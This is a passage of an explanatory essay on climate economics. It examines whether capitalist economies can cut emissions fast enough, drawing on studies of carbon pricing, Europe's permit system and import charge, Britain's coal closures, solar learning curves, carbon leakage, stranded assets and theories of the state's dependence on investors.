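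A subsidy for clean research can reverse the process. Suppose clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology and the elasticity is 3. Clean research then earns about 40% as much as dirty research, so a subsidy of roughly 150% of its profits would lead scientists to switch to it. Dirty technology then stops improving while clean technology catches up. Once it has caught up, clean research pays better even without the subsidy, and the government can withdraw it. But catching up would take 35 years at the 2% annual progress that Acemoglu and colleagues assumed.

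The best policy in the model combines this subsidy, which redirects research, with a carbon tax, which reduces today's emissions. In one simulation, a government that used only the tax had to start it 40 times higher than under the combined policy. Delay is harmful because dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime. With an elasticity of 10 and almost equal weight on future generations, waiting ten years reduced welfare as much as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption.

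In the model, a temporary subsidy is enough only if the clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of at least 1.5, and the environment is still in good enough condition. If the elasticity is between 1 and 1.5, progress in clean technology makes the whole economy richer and raises demand for the dirty input as well. Dirty production then keeps growing even though dirty technology has stopped improving, so the government has to restrain it permanently. If the elasticity is below 1, the economy needs more of the dirty input to grow at all, and the only way to prevent disaster is to stop growth.

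The simulation results vary widely even above the threshold. With an elasticity of 10, clean inputs made up 90% of the total within 30 years. With an elasticity of 3, that took over a century, even though all research switched to clean technology immediately. When the simulated government also gave less weight to the future, research switched only after about 50 years, and temperatures rose for about 300 years, nearly to the 6°C that counts as disaster in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate the true elasticity, but they argued that it should be high if people can store and transport renewable energy efficiently.

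Some direct evidence supports the mechanism. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by the economist David Popp, who found in patent data from 1970 to 1994 that higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions. In a later review, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues report that firms' past choices between green and dirty innovation influence their later ones. This weakens the second half of the profit premise, because much of the profit advantage of fossil fuels may come from earlier investment, whose effects policy can undo.

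But the model leaves out much of what critics of capitalism worry about. Its machines last for only one period, so nobody owns an old coal plant and lobbies to keep it open. It has one government, which faces no foreign rivals and carries out the best policy as soon as it knows what that is.

### What carbon prices have achieved

Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) searched 16,748 articles and found 80 studies that compared actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without a carbon price. Their meta-analysis combined the studies' 483 estimates, which covered 21 carbon pricing schemes, and found that the schemes reduced emissions by 10.4% on average. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish clear effects than unclear ones, which exaggerates such averages. When the team used only the estimates precise enough to detect a realistic effect, about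 30% of the total, the average fell to 6.8%.

*The Power of Carbon Pricing* (Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) has since re-examined whether the evidence justifies the claim that 17 of the 21 schemes cut emissions substantially, and the press release's headline, "Carbon pricing works". Nearly half of the studies in the original analysis had a medium or high risk of bias, although removing them hardly changed the average. The largest reduction, 21%, was in a scheme for power plants in the north-eastern United States, where the permit price averaged only $3. Cheap shale gas arrived at about the same time, which makes the effect of the permits hard to isolate.

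These reductions are also small compared with what the climate targets require. They are lasting drops below the expected level of emissions, but most of the studies do not assume that the drops grow each year. A single drop of 6.8% equals about two and a half years of cuts on UNEP's path to below 2°C, or little more than one year of cuts on its strictest path. If every scheme now in force had reduced the emissions it covers by 6.8%, world emissions would be only about 2% lower than without carbon pricing.

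Higher prices might do much more, but there is little direct evidence. Fewer than ten of the studies covered schemes with average prices above $30. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found no relationship between a scheme's price and its effect on emissions. China's regional pilot schemes cut emissions by 13.1% at prices below $8, while the EU's system cut them by 7.3% at about $20. China probably had more cheap reductions to make, so this comparison does not show that raising the price in one place would have no effect. Emissions in Sweden and Britain fell further when their carbon prices went up, and when fuel prices rise by 10%, people eventually use about 3–8% less fuel.

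*World's largest study shows carbon pricing reduces emissions*, a summary by the Australian National University, describes a comparison of countries with and without carbon prices. Annual emissions growth differed by five percentage points between the two groups, and the researchers attributed about two of those points to carbon pricing. That effect would soon add up to more than the average effect in the meta-analysis. But countries that adopt carbon prices tend to differ in many other ways, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they could measure.

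In a 2024 study in *Science*, Annika Stechemesser and colleagues looked for sudden drops in emissions in 41 countries and then checked which policies came just before. Only 63 large drops matched any of about 1,500 policies. A policy that reduces emissions gradually leaves no sudden drop to find, so this result doesn't justify headlines such as Mridul's *96% of Climate Policies Don't Work*. Taxes were the only kind of policy that did about as well alone as in combination with others. But the researchers found no large cut from pricing in any developing country's electricity sector, and most of the growth in electricity demand is in developing countries.

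### Europe's permits and Britain's coal plants

The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005 and covers power stations, heavy industry and some flights and shipping. Governments issued too many permits at first, and their price fell almost to zero in 2007. After the financial crisis, factories produced less and needed fewer permits, and from 2012 to 2017 the price was mostly below €10. Reforms then removed surplus permits and lowered the limit on emissions, and the price briefly reached €100 in 2023.

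By 2024, the power stations and factories in the system emitted about half as much as in 2005. That is an average fall of 3.6% a year, faster than the 2.7% on UNEP's path to below 2°C but well short of the 5.7% on its strictest path. Private owners made most of the production decisions throughout, so the record counts against the claim that no predominantly capitalist economy could make deep cuts, at least in electricity. It is weaker evidence that permits caused the fall. The 7.3% estimate comes mostly from years with low permit prices, and recession, energy efficiency and subsidies for renewables also reduced emissions. Some heavy industry may also have moved abroad, which the EU's new charge on imports is meant to discourage.

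British coal plants closed much faster. Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, shut on 30 September 2024. From 2013 the government charged power companies a carbon tax on top of the price of EU permits. By 2016 the tax had risen to £18 per tonne, when a permit cost around £4. Together the tax and permit cost roughly $30 per tonne, the switching price in the example above. Gas was also fairly cheap that year, and coal's share of electricity fell from over a fifth in 2015 to about 9% in 2016.

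The carbon tax was one of several causes of coal's decline. European limits on sulphur and other air pollutants had already forced several old coal plants to close or install expensive filters. Subsidised wind farms took a growing share of the market, demand for electricity fell, and one large station switched to burning wood. In 2015 the government also announced that coal power would end by 2025, which discouraged owners from paying for repairs.

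Private companies owned nearly all of Britain's coal plants and closed them because the plants no longer made money. Coal's share of the power supply fell from two fifths to nothing in twelve years without nationalisation, so profit-seeking owners can abandon an important fossil fuel quickly when government policy makes it unprofitable. But conditions in Britain were unusually favourable, because its coal plants were old, its gas plants had spare capacity, and its coal mining industry had already lost most of its workers and political influence. Replacing coal with gas is also easier than eliminating gas, which still emits CO2 and which wind and solar power cannot yet replace in every hour of the year.

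### How solar power became cheap

Since the 1970s, the price of solar panels has fallen by about a fifth, or a little more, each time the total capacity ever produced has doubled. Economists call this kind of relationship a learning curve. If each doubling cuts the price by 20%, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in the total ever produced, cut it by 89%.

The curve matters for the profit premise because early buyers pay more than the panels are worth to them, and later buyers benefit. No competing firm could recover that early loss from the rest of the world, so the knowledge gained from early production is partly a public good. Governments paid for much of that knowledge. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed solar owners a high price for their electricity for twenty years. German customers funded this guarantee through their electricity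 bills. Chinese manufacturers, helped by local governments and state banks, built factories to supply this market and then competed so hard that many lost money.

It is harder to say how much of the fall in solar panel prices came from growth in production, because people also buy more panels when they are cheap. Research, cheap silicon and larger factories also contributed. Solar capacity grew about twelvefold in the decade to 2025. If costs fell by 20% each time capacity doubled, that growth would have cut them by a little over half, but the IEA's figures for complete solar farms show a fall of about 80%. Some of the difference may be temporary, because manufacturers have been selling panels for less than they cost to make.

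Solar power follows the model of directed research quite closely. Public money gave a backward technology a market, private firms improved it, and it now attracts investment in places that never subsidised it, such as Pakistan. But the prediction that support can then end is only partly true so far. Panels no longer need subsidies to be cheap, but many large solar farms still need a contract to be profitable. Solar power at noon is a poor substitute for gas power on a winter evening, and this matters more as solar farms are added. The drop in capture prices is a sign of this. Batteries and long power lines could make the two closer substitutes, so public money may now achieve more if spent on them than on panels.

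### Where pollution is still free

Carbon pricing has spread since 2010, when it covered 7% of the world's CO2 emissions, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*. By May 2026, the World Bank counted 87 schemes covering just over 29% of all greenhouse gas emissions. The average price has doubled in a decade, and the schemes raised $107 billion in 2025. India and Vietnam made the most important advances of the past year. Yet even if every scheme now in development went ahead, coverage would reach only about a third of emissions.

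Most prices are also too low to change much. The OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates 2025* covers 79 countries and counts fuel duties as well as carbon taxes and permits. Even on this broad measure, 56% of emissions were not priced at all in 2023. About 11% were priced at €60 or more per tonne, and 4% at €120 or more.

Many of the highest rates are on petrol and diesel, which governments have long taxed to raise revenue. The rate on petrol averaged €99 per tonne. Coal, the dirtiest of the main fuels, averaged only €13 where it had a permit price. In electricity, 77% of CO2 emissions faced some price, but only about 4% faced more than €30, roughly the level at which gas replaced the coal plant in the example. Only 29% of industry's CO2 emissions from energy use faced any price, and no country charged for methane and nitrous oxide from farming.

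Critics of capitalism can fairly object that the best examples come from electricity generation. Power plants are large, few in number and easy to monitor, and customers cannot tell coal power from wind power. According to the OECD, electricity accounts for about 36% of CO2 emissions from energy use, or little more than a quarter of all greenhouse gas emissions. Steelworks, cement kilns, airliners and cattle have fewer good substitutes, and the cleaner ones often cost much more. In the model's terms, temporary support may not be enough for these industries. Their record so far does not settle the matter, because hardly any government has kept a high price on their emissions for long.

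### Whether governments can write enough rules

Governments mostly regulate instead of taxing. The American legal scholar Jonathan Adler doubts that regulation can work at the scale and speed required. His *Climate Liberalism and Decarbonization* (2025) compares conventional environmental regulation with central planning, because officials have to collect detailed knowledge about thousands of industries, decide what each should do, and predict which technologies will succeed. A standard that is easy to meet changes little, but one that relies on a future invention may be impossible to meet, as California found when it tried to require zero-emission cars in the 1990s.

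Adler also points to limits on how many rules a government can produce. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has issued fewer than six major rules a year on average since 2001. A climate bill that passed the House of Representatives under President Obama, but not the Senate, would have required up to 145, which would take about 24 years at six a year. The EPA also estimated that applying one of its existing permit systems to greenhouse gases would raise applications from 280 to over 40,000 a year. Regulation can also hold back clean energy. Adler cites a wind farm planned for Lake Erie, which its developers pursued from 2007 until they effectively gave up in 2023.

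These figures reflect American administrative law more than regulation in general. The EPA issued 24 major rules in 2024, so it can exceed its usual pace. Rules also do not have to cover every polluter. A ban on new petrol cars applies to a few dozen manufacturers, and Britain's deadline for ending coal power applied to about a dozen power stations. Adler himself thinks that existing American law works tolerably well for cars, and that mandates can spread a technology once it exists. Solar power is harder to reconcile with his view, because Germany chose a technology that was far from competitive and paid above the market price until it improved. But governments have also backed many failures, so one success does not prove that officials choose well.

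Adler objects to detailed rules, but he does not conclude that capitalism has to end. He favours a carbon tax, which lets firms find the cheapest way to cut emissions and requires far fewer decisions by officials. He would add prizes for inventions and faster permits for power lines and clean energy projects. He concedes that carbon taxes are often unpopular and that politicians are unlikely to set one high enough to reflect all the damage from emissions. His solution therefore also depends on governments imposing a tax that most have so far avoided.

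### Whether the incentives can work in time

Turner and Terzi are more confident, for different reasons, that capitalist countries will adopt the necessary policies. In a 2019 essay for Project Syndicate, Turner called for high carbon taxes announced well in advance, tariffs on imports from countries without such taxes, and a date for ending sales of petrol cars. He argued that these policies are not anti-capitalist, because they would direct competition and the search for profit towards cleaner technology. Terzi expects voters to demand regulation as floods and heatwaves make climate change harder to ignore. Regulation would then create a market for clean products, and the first companies to succeed in it would earn the profits they need to expand.

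The first step in Terzi's account, in which concern turns into law, is the least secure. Writing in 2022, he cited Europe's and California's bans on new fossil-fuelled cars as examples. In 2025 Congress voted to revoke California's permission to impose its ban, and the European Commission proposed weakening the European one. Companies that had invested early in electric cars lost some of the advantage the bans would have given them. If firms expect governments to weaken or revoke a rule, they may not invest, even if the rule is strict.

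Turner admits that lobbyists have delayed taxes and regulations, and that the lost decades are partly capitalism's fault. But in 2019 he thought that rich countries could reach net-zero emissions by 2050 at fairly low cost, because most equipment needs replacing within 30 years anyway. Owners could buy clean replacements as equipment wore out, and would seldom have to scrap anything that still worked.

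If equipment lasts 30 years and its ages are evenly spread, a third of it wears out in any decade. Replacing each worn-out item with a clean one would cut emissions from that equipment by about 33% in ten years. This would satisfy UNEP's path to below 2°C, which requires a 24% cut by 2035, but not its strictest path, which requires 45%. Even the 33% cut would require that nobody buy another gas boiler or petrol car from now on. The ages are also not evenly spread. Most of China's coal plants were built after 2005, so comparatively few will be 30 years old by 2035. To meet the strictest path, owners would have to close many working plants early and lose the income they had expected from them.

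## Whether governments can impose costs that investors dislike

A government that closed working plants early would destroy income their owners had counted on, and many of the same owners and lenders decide whether to build the country's next factory. If the investment premise is right that governments cannot risk driving these investors away, the design of a carbon tax hardly matters, because no government could set the tax high enough.

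### How investors can block a policy without organising

Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, a 2020 reprint of a 1977 essay by the American sociologist Fred Block, explains why officials might protect business without anyone telling them to. Whatever their politics, officials need a reasonably healthy economy, because a slump reduces tax revenue, makes borrowing harder and turns voters against them. Private owners make most investment decisions, so they can cause a slump by investing less. They can do this without coordinating, or thinking about politics beyond its effect on their profits. Each firm considers whether taxes will rise, workers are likely to strike and the economy will grow. Block calls the sum of these judgments business confidence. He treats lobbying and campaign donations as secondary, since officials would hesitate to alarm investors even without such pressure.

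Block, drawing partly on Chile under Salvador Allende, describes what typically happens when a left-wing government wins office and attempts major reforms. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. If the government goes ahead, firms raise prices to protect their profits, and money leaves the country. The government then restricts prices, imports and transfers abroad, which gives firms further reasons not to invest. Unemployment rises, and the government retreats, loses the next election or falls in a coup.

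President Mitterrand's government took office in France in 1981, raised wages and benefits, and nationalised large banks and manufacturers. Money left the country, the government devalued the franc three times in eighteen months, and in 1983 it turned to austerity. The episode shows that capital flight can push a government to reverse its policies, but only under particular conditions. France was trying to hold a fixed exchange rate while stimulating its economy during a recession among its trading partners. A carbon tax requires neither a fixed exchange rate nor a stimulus.

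Block also identifies times when the veto fails. In a major war, governments control the movement of capital and military orders keep factories busy, although American firms still bargained for generous terms before converting to war production. In a depression, investors have little investment left to withdraw. Franklin Roosevelt took the United States off the gold standard in 1933 without causing the usual capital flight, because investors saw no safer country for their money.

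In his 2020 epilogue for Jacobin, Block hoped that the pandemic slump would give a new Democratic government similar freedom to pass a Green New Deal, a programme of public investment to cut fossil fuel use and reduce inequality. The Democrats won, but their main climate law, passed in 2022, relied on tax credits for clean energy and included no general carbon price. By then unemployment was below 4%, so investors again had plenty of investment to withdraw. The outcome fits Block's account, but it could equally be because the Democrats had no votes to spare in the Senate.

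The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is harder for Block to explain. Congress passed it without a major mobilisation or a depression, and the EPA later estimated that complying with it cost about half a trillion dollars over twenty years. Business investment did not collapse. Block allows for concessions in ordinary times when popular pressure is strong, but he expects business confidence to prevent the expensive ones.

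The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion in his 1982 article "The Market as Prison". He argued that many reforms automatically cause unemployment or a sluggish economy, as Farrelly explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007). If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, or imposed the strictest possible environmental rules, firms would hire fewer people or leave. The government cannot order firms to invest, so it has to induce them. In an earlier book, which Blokland discusses in *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom wrote that officials who understand their jobs will give business a privileged position without being "bribed, duped, or pressured".

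Blokland applies this to Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people. State ministers courted the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, and began changing zoning plans and clearing forest for a factory that would start with 12,000 jobs. But they did not give Tesla everything it wanted. Environmental tests and local objections delayed the permits, and the factory opened in March 2022, eight months after production was due to start. Unlike Lindblom's examples, the case also implies that officials who depend on investment will court anyone who invests, including makers of electric cars. Their dependence therefore favours fossil fuels only while fossil fuels offer the most investment and jobs.

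### Who chooses wages, investment and taxes

Block and Lindblom assume that owners will invest less if a government takes much more of their income. *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein 1988) uses a formal model to check whether they would.

The model grew out of an earlier one about wages, which Przeworski describes in an introduction to part of Wallerstein's *Selected Works* (2008). In the earlier model, a single union covering all workers chooses labour's share of income, and competing firms then choose how much to invest. Suppose a machine costs 100 and adds 20 a year to the income that workers and owners divide. If workers take half, the owner earns 10%. If they take three quarters, the owner earns 5% and may not buy the next machine. The union foresees this and restrains its wage demands, if its members care enough about future income. Frieden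 and Przeworski explain in the *General Introduction* to the same volume that Przeworski and Wallerstein extended the argument to a government that represents workers, which would limit taxes for the same reason.

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) show that a government may not need to avoid imposing costs that investors dislike, because it can choose what kind of tax to levy. They found that with the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment, even though private owners still decide how much to invest.

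A tax on the profits that owners consume, but not on those they invest, need not make investment less attractive. Suppose an owner has made a profit of 1 and can either spend it or invest it for a year at 10%. With a permanent 50% tax, spending the profit now buys 0.50 of consumption. Investing it gives 1.10 next year, which buys 0.55 after tax, so the return is still 10%. The government in effect becomes a half partner in the investment, forgoing 0.50 of tax this year and collecting 0.55 next year. If it passes the revenue on to workers, it can redistribute a great deal without reducing the owner's return.

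The result changes if the tax starts only next year. The owner can then consume the whole 1 now or invest it and consume 0.55 later. In general, if the investment earns *r*, the tax rate is *t*₀ this year and *t*₁ next year, the owner's return is

(1 + *r*) × (1 − *t*₁) / (1 − *t*₀) − 1

The level of the tax cancels out if it stays the same, and only the expected change matters.

| Tax this year | Tax next year | Consumption given up now | Consumption gained next year | Return |
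|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.10 | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.50 | 0.495 | −1% |
| 0% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.55 | −45% |

An increase of five points, from 50% to 55%, eliminates the return. An owner who can wait loses less. If the tax starts next year and the owner leaves the money invested for ten years, the return is 2.6% a year instead of 10%.

Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore concluded that the theory of structural dependence is statically false but may be dynamically true. A policy that would not reduce investment once in place can reduce it while investors are waiting for it. This partly supports Block's account, in which business confidence falls as soon as the left wins an election, before it has passed any laws. A government could avoid the problem by starting a tax on the day it announced it. But a party that campaigns on a new tax has to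 announce it long before it can collect it, and may face voters again while investment is still low.

The static result also depends on the kind of tax. An ordinary 50% tax on all profits, with no deduction for investment, leaves the owner 0.50 of each 1.00 of profit to spend or invest. Investing that 0.50 at 10% earns 0.05, of which the government takes half, so the return falls to 5% even if everyone knows the tax is permanent. Most countries' company taxes fall between this tax and the one in the model, because firms can deduct the cost of a machine but usually have to spread the deduction over several years. Estonia comes closest to the model. Since 2000 it has taxed company profits only when companies pay them out, although at rates far below 50%.

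### What governments did when investment fell

Corporate tax rates have fallen in most rich countries since the mid-1970s, and many people blame investors' growing freedom to move money abroad. *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski 1995) disputes this, arguing that this freedom adds to the constraints on governments only when investors expect taxes to rise. If taxes are stable, a government can collect a lot from profits that owners do not reinvest, whether or not capital is mobile. This shows that governments had an alternative to cutting taxes, but not that they knew of it or could have persuaded investors that the tax would stay the same.

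*Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (Swank 1992) found that low business investment went together with lower taxes in 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. The reductions in corporate taxes were larger during economic crises, when governments also cut personal income taxes. But the effects were fairly small. Swank concluded that governments had choices, and that some may have combined tax relief for business with policies their own supporters wanted.

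Swank's findings are good evidence that investors do not have a strict veto over policy. But if officials anticipate investors' reactions, as Block and Lindblom say they do, many costly policies never reach a vote and so don't appear in any record of tax changes. Swank also studied taxes on profits and incomes, whereas climate policy aims to discourage some investments and encourage others.

### Why a carbon tax need not reduce total investment

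A tax on all profits makes every project less attractive, whereas a carbon tax makes coal plants less attractive and, by raising the price of electricity, makes wind farms more attractive. Suppose investors require a return of 7%. Without the carbon tax, a new coal plant would earn them 9% and a wind farm 6%, so they build the coal plant. With the tax, the coal plant would earn 4% and the wind farm 8%, so they build the wind farm. They earn a little less than before, but they still invest. Total investment may even rise, because a wind farm costs more to build than a coal plant but uses no fuel.

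If investors believe a carbon tax is coming, they stop building coal plants before it takes effect, which is what the government wants. The problem arises when they cannot tell whether the tax will come or whether the next government will repeal it. The table shows the average return investors would expect, depending on how likely they think the tax is to apply over the life of the plant.

| Chance that the tax applies | Coal plant | Wind farm | What investors build |
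|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0% | 6.0% | Coal plant |
| 30% | 7.5% | 6.6% | Coal plant |
| 45% | 6.75% | 6.9% | Neither |
| 60% | 6.0% | 7.2% | Wind farm |
| 100% | 4.0% | 8.0% | Wind farm |

When the chance is between 40% and 50%, investors build neither plant, although they would build one or the other if they knew what the government would do. This looks like a capital strike from outside. A firmer commitment to the tax would end it, as would a fixed-price contract that guaranteed the wind farm's income whatever happened to the tax, but a weaker policy might not.

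The example assumes that a clean alternative exists and that the tax makes it profitable. A cement maker may have no affordable alternative. A tax may then reduce investment in cement until cement prices rise enough to cover the cost of cleaner production, or until customers use less cement.

### Whether owners of oil and coal would extract faster

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a different danger, which he called the green paradox. Owners of oil or coal who expect a heavy tax later may hurry to extract and sell it before the tax starts, which lowers the price of fuel and raises emissions in the meantime.

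Suppose an oil owner can make a profit of $50 a barrel today or $82 in ten years, and can earn 5% a year on other investments. Selling now and investing the $50 would give about $81 after ten years, so waiting is slightly more profitable. If the owner expects a tax of $30 a barrel by then, waiting gives only $52, and selling now is much better. But if the government charged $30 immediately and raised the tax by 5% a year, the owner would still wait, because selling now would leave $20, which would grow to about $32.60, while waiting would leave about $33.10. As with the tax on consumed profits, the damage comes mainly from expecting the tax to become heavier. In Sinn's account, the danger is a tax that grows faster than the interest rate.

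The evidence suggests that expecting future limits on emissions raises emissions beforehand, but only slightly. Derek Lemoine (2017) found that coal futures prices rose when a climate bill that would have limited American emissions after 2013 unexpectedly collapsed in the Senate in 2010. He estimated that expectations of the bill had increased emissions by about 12 million tonnes of CO2, or roughly 0.2% of annual American emissions. Corrado Di Maria, Ian Lange and Edwin van der Werf (2014) found that coal prices fell between the announcement and the start of American limits on sulphur pollution, but they found only weak signs that power plants burned more coal.

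Sinn's argument works best for fuel that owners can extract quickly from existing wells and mines. Extracting faster usually requires new wells and mines, which take years to pay for themselves, and an owner who expects a heavy tax has good reason not to open them. Britain's coal plant owners similarly spent less on repairs once the government had set a closing date.

### Whether factories move abroad

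Investors can also respond by building elsewhere. Gordon and Hines (2002), in *International Taxation*, review the theory that taxing returns on local investment badly hurts small open economies. If investors can earn 5% anywhere in the world, a small country that takes 20% of their returns will attract only projects that earn at least 6.25% before tax. Investors lose little because they can take their money elsewhere, so the burden falls on the country's workers and landowners, who are left with less equipment and fewer employers. Wallerstein and Przeworski's tax avoids this problem by exempting reinvested profits, but a carbon price doesn't avoid it if a factory can escape the price by moving.

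Carbon leakage occurs when one country's emissions cuts cause emissions to rise elsewhere. A conventional steelworks emits about 2 tonnes of CO2 for each tonne of steel. If a permit to emit one tonne of CO2 costs €75, a European plant pays €150 more per tonne of steel than a foreign plant that pays nothing for its emissions. If shipping costs €50 per tonne, buyers can save €100 by importing, and the foreign plant may be no cleaner. Leakage can also occur without any factory moving, because if Europe burns less coal and oil, their world prices fall and other countries burn more.

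Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) combined the results of 25 studies that used economic models to predict leakage. Without a charge on imports, the average prediction was 14%. A country that cut its emissions by 100 tonnes would therefore cause 14 tonnes of new emissions abroad, which would make its carbon price less effective but not futile.

Studies of Europe's permit system have mostly found little sign that it pushes emissions abroad. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) examined more than 1,100 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no evidence that they moved emissions out of Europe. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues (2024) compared French manufacturers inside and outside the system. Those inside cut their emissions by 14–16%, mainly by investing in cleaner equipment, with no detectable fall in output or jobs and no sign that they bought more carbon-intensive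 goods from abroad. Simone Borghesi, Chiara Franco and Giovanni Marin (2020) found some relocation among Italian firms, which expanded production at their foreign subsidiaries, especially in heavily traded industries.

These findings do not show that a high carbon price would be harmless. Permits were cheap for most of the years studied, and governments gave most of them to manufacturers for free. Larger cost increases have driven production away. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, European fertiliser makers shut down much of their ammonia production, which uses gas as both fuel and raw material, and Europe imported more. The rise in gas prices added far more to their costs than carbon permits had.

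Firms can move more easily within a country than across borders, and the Clean Air Act caused many such moves. The economist Michael Greenstone (2002) compared American counties with dirty air, where the rules were strict, with counties where they were looser. Over fifteen years, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs moved to the looser counties, so the country as a whole lost fewer. County governments free to set their own rules would have had strong reasons to keep them loose. Congress had more freedom to impose strict rules because they covered every place a firm could move without leaving the country.

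### Europe's charge on imports

The European Union has tried to extend that freedom to its carbon price. For years it protected manufacturers by giving them free permits in proportion to their output. Free permits still reward a steelworks for cutting its emissions, but they keep steel cheap, which weakens the incentive for builders and carmakers to use less steel or switch to cleaner materials.

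The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is meant to replace the free permits. It applies to cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023, importers only had to report emissions. Since 1 January 2026, they have owed a charge tied to the price of EU permits, less any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. In the steel example, a full charge would add €150 to the cost of the foreign steel, so its maker would gain no advantage from avoiding the carbon price.

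The charge starts small because it rises only as the EU phases out free permits. Under the timetable adopted in 2023, importers of steel that matches the EU's benchmark for free permits pay for 2.5% of its emissions in 2026, 48.5% in 2030 and all of them from 2034. If making a tonne of steel emits 2 tonnes of CO2 and the carbon price is €75 per tonne, the charge per tonne of steel is €3.75 in 2026, about €73 in 2030 and €150 in 2034. Importers of dirtier steel also pay for all emissions above the benchmark. Importers will not buy certificates for 2026 goods until February 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how the charge affects trade or investment.

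In the models covered by Branger and Quirion's review, charges on imports reduced average leakage from 14% to 6%. The EU's version has several gaps. It does not help European steelmakers compete outside Europe, where their rivals may still pay nothing for carbon. A foreign producer with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean plant's output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Manufacturers can also import finished products made from untaxed steel, though in December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the charge to many of these products. Still, the charge shows that a large market can tax an industry heavily without necessarily driving its customers to foreign producers.

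### How far the constraint reaches

Fear of losing investment has shaped climate policies even where it has not prevented them. Sweden introduced one of the world's first carbon taxes in 1991. Two years later it cut the rate for manufacturers to a quarter of what households and service businesses paid. It removed the last of the discount only in 2018, by which time the largest plants were paying for EU permits instead. Like the EU with its free permits, Sweden protected the industries most able to leave and charged others more. This is roughly what Block would expect officials to do when the public demands a policy that business dislikes.

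Existing carbon prices are also a limited test of what investors will tolerate. The $107 billion they raised in 2025 was about 0.1% of the world's income. A price of $100 per tonne on all fossil CO2 would raise about $3.8 trillion at current emissions, about 35 times as much. Most of this would be a transfer, which governments could return to households or use to cut other taxes, but owners of fossil fuels and heavy industry would still lose a great deal. Nobody has observed how investors respond to a change that large, and a government that introduced it without warning would be taking a serious risk.

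The claim that governments cannot impose costs on investors is therefore too strong. But governments that rely on private investment do risk losing some of it when they leave investors uncertain about future policy, or when the costs fall on industries that can move and have no affordable way to become cleaner. Small countries and governments that need to borrow heavily have less freedom to impose such costs. The risk is greatest between a policy's announcement and its start, which is a political problem for any government facing an election in that period.

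The threat of relocation is a serious obstacle to cleaning up steel, cement and fertilisers. It matters much less for power stations, buildings and road transport, which together emit far more and have to stay close to the people who use them. Expensive electricity can still drive away an aluminium smelter, but a government can compensate the smelter while still charging the coal plant that supplies it for its emissions. Because the coal plant cannot leave the country, the threat of relocation does not explain why so many governments charge its owner little or nothing.

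## How owners of fossil assets defend them in politics

The owner of a coal plant cannot move it abroad, but can lobby against a carbon price, donate to candidates who oppose one, and sue the agency that limits the plant's emissions. According to the power premise, such owners have the means and the motive to block climate policy. The motive is easy to establish, but it is harder to tell whether they can block a policy or only delay and weaken it, partly because voters often dislike the same policies.

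### Why ten firms can outweigh 100 million people

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a policy would cost ten firms $100 million each and benefit 100 million people by $20 each. The firms would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $2 billion, so the policy is worth having.

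Now suppose a $30 million lobbying campaign would lower the policy's chance of passing by ten percentage points. Each firm would contribute $3 million and save $10 million on average. Even if six firms refused to contribute, the other four would profit from funding the campaign themselves. The public would lose $200 million on average, or $2 a person, and could fund an equally large opposing campaign for 30 cents each. But nobody's 30 cents makes a noticeable difference, so most people will free ride. The firms are tempted to do the same, but ten firms can see who hasn't paid, and they probably already have a trade association.

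Olson's argument explains why the firms have an advantage, but they do not always win. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 even though it imposed large costs on well-organised industries. The political scientist James Q. Wilson attributed such laws to politicians and activists who win votes or a reputation by taking up the cause of a scattered public. Since the public in the example gains twice what the firms lose, a government could also pay the firms to drop their opposition, as Britain paid slave owners in the 1830s.

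### What the owners stand to lose

A stranded asset is a mine, well, plant or other property that loses its value before the end of its expected life because of policy or new technology. Suppose a coal plant would earn its owner $50 million a year for another 20 years, and investors require a return of 8%. Those earnings are worth about $491 million today, which is what the owner loses if the government closes the plant now. If the government closes it in ten years, the owner loses only about $155 million. Owners therefore benefit from delaying a policy even if they can't defeat it permanently, and in this case a single year's delay is worth $46 million.

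Estimates of the total differ because researchers count different assets and assume different policies. Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues (2022) examined 43,439 oil and gas production sites and estimated lost profits of more than $1 trillion if investors came to expect stricter climate policy. *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism* (Srivastav and Rafaty, 2022) cites a figure of $10 trillion for all assets at risk.

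Semieniuk and colleagues also traced the sites to their ultimate owners through 1.8 million companies. Private investors bore most of the risk, chiefly in rich countries and often through pension funds. They later found that the richest tenth of Americans would bear about two thirds of American investors' losses, but would lose less than 1% of their wealth. Most shareholders could therefore absorb the loss fairly easily. Governments are also major owners, since state companies produce more than half of the world's oil and gas.

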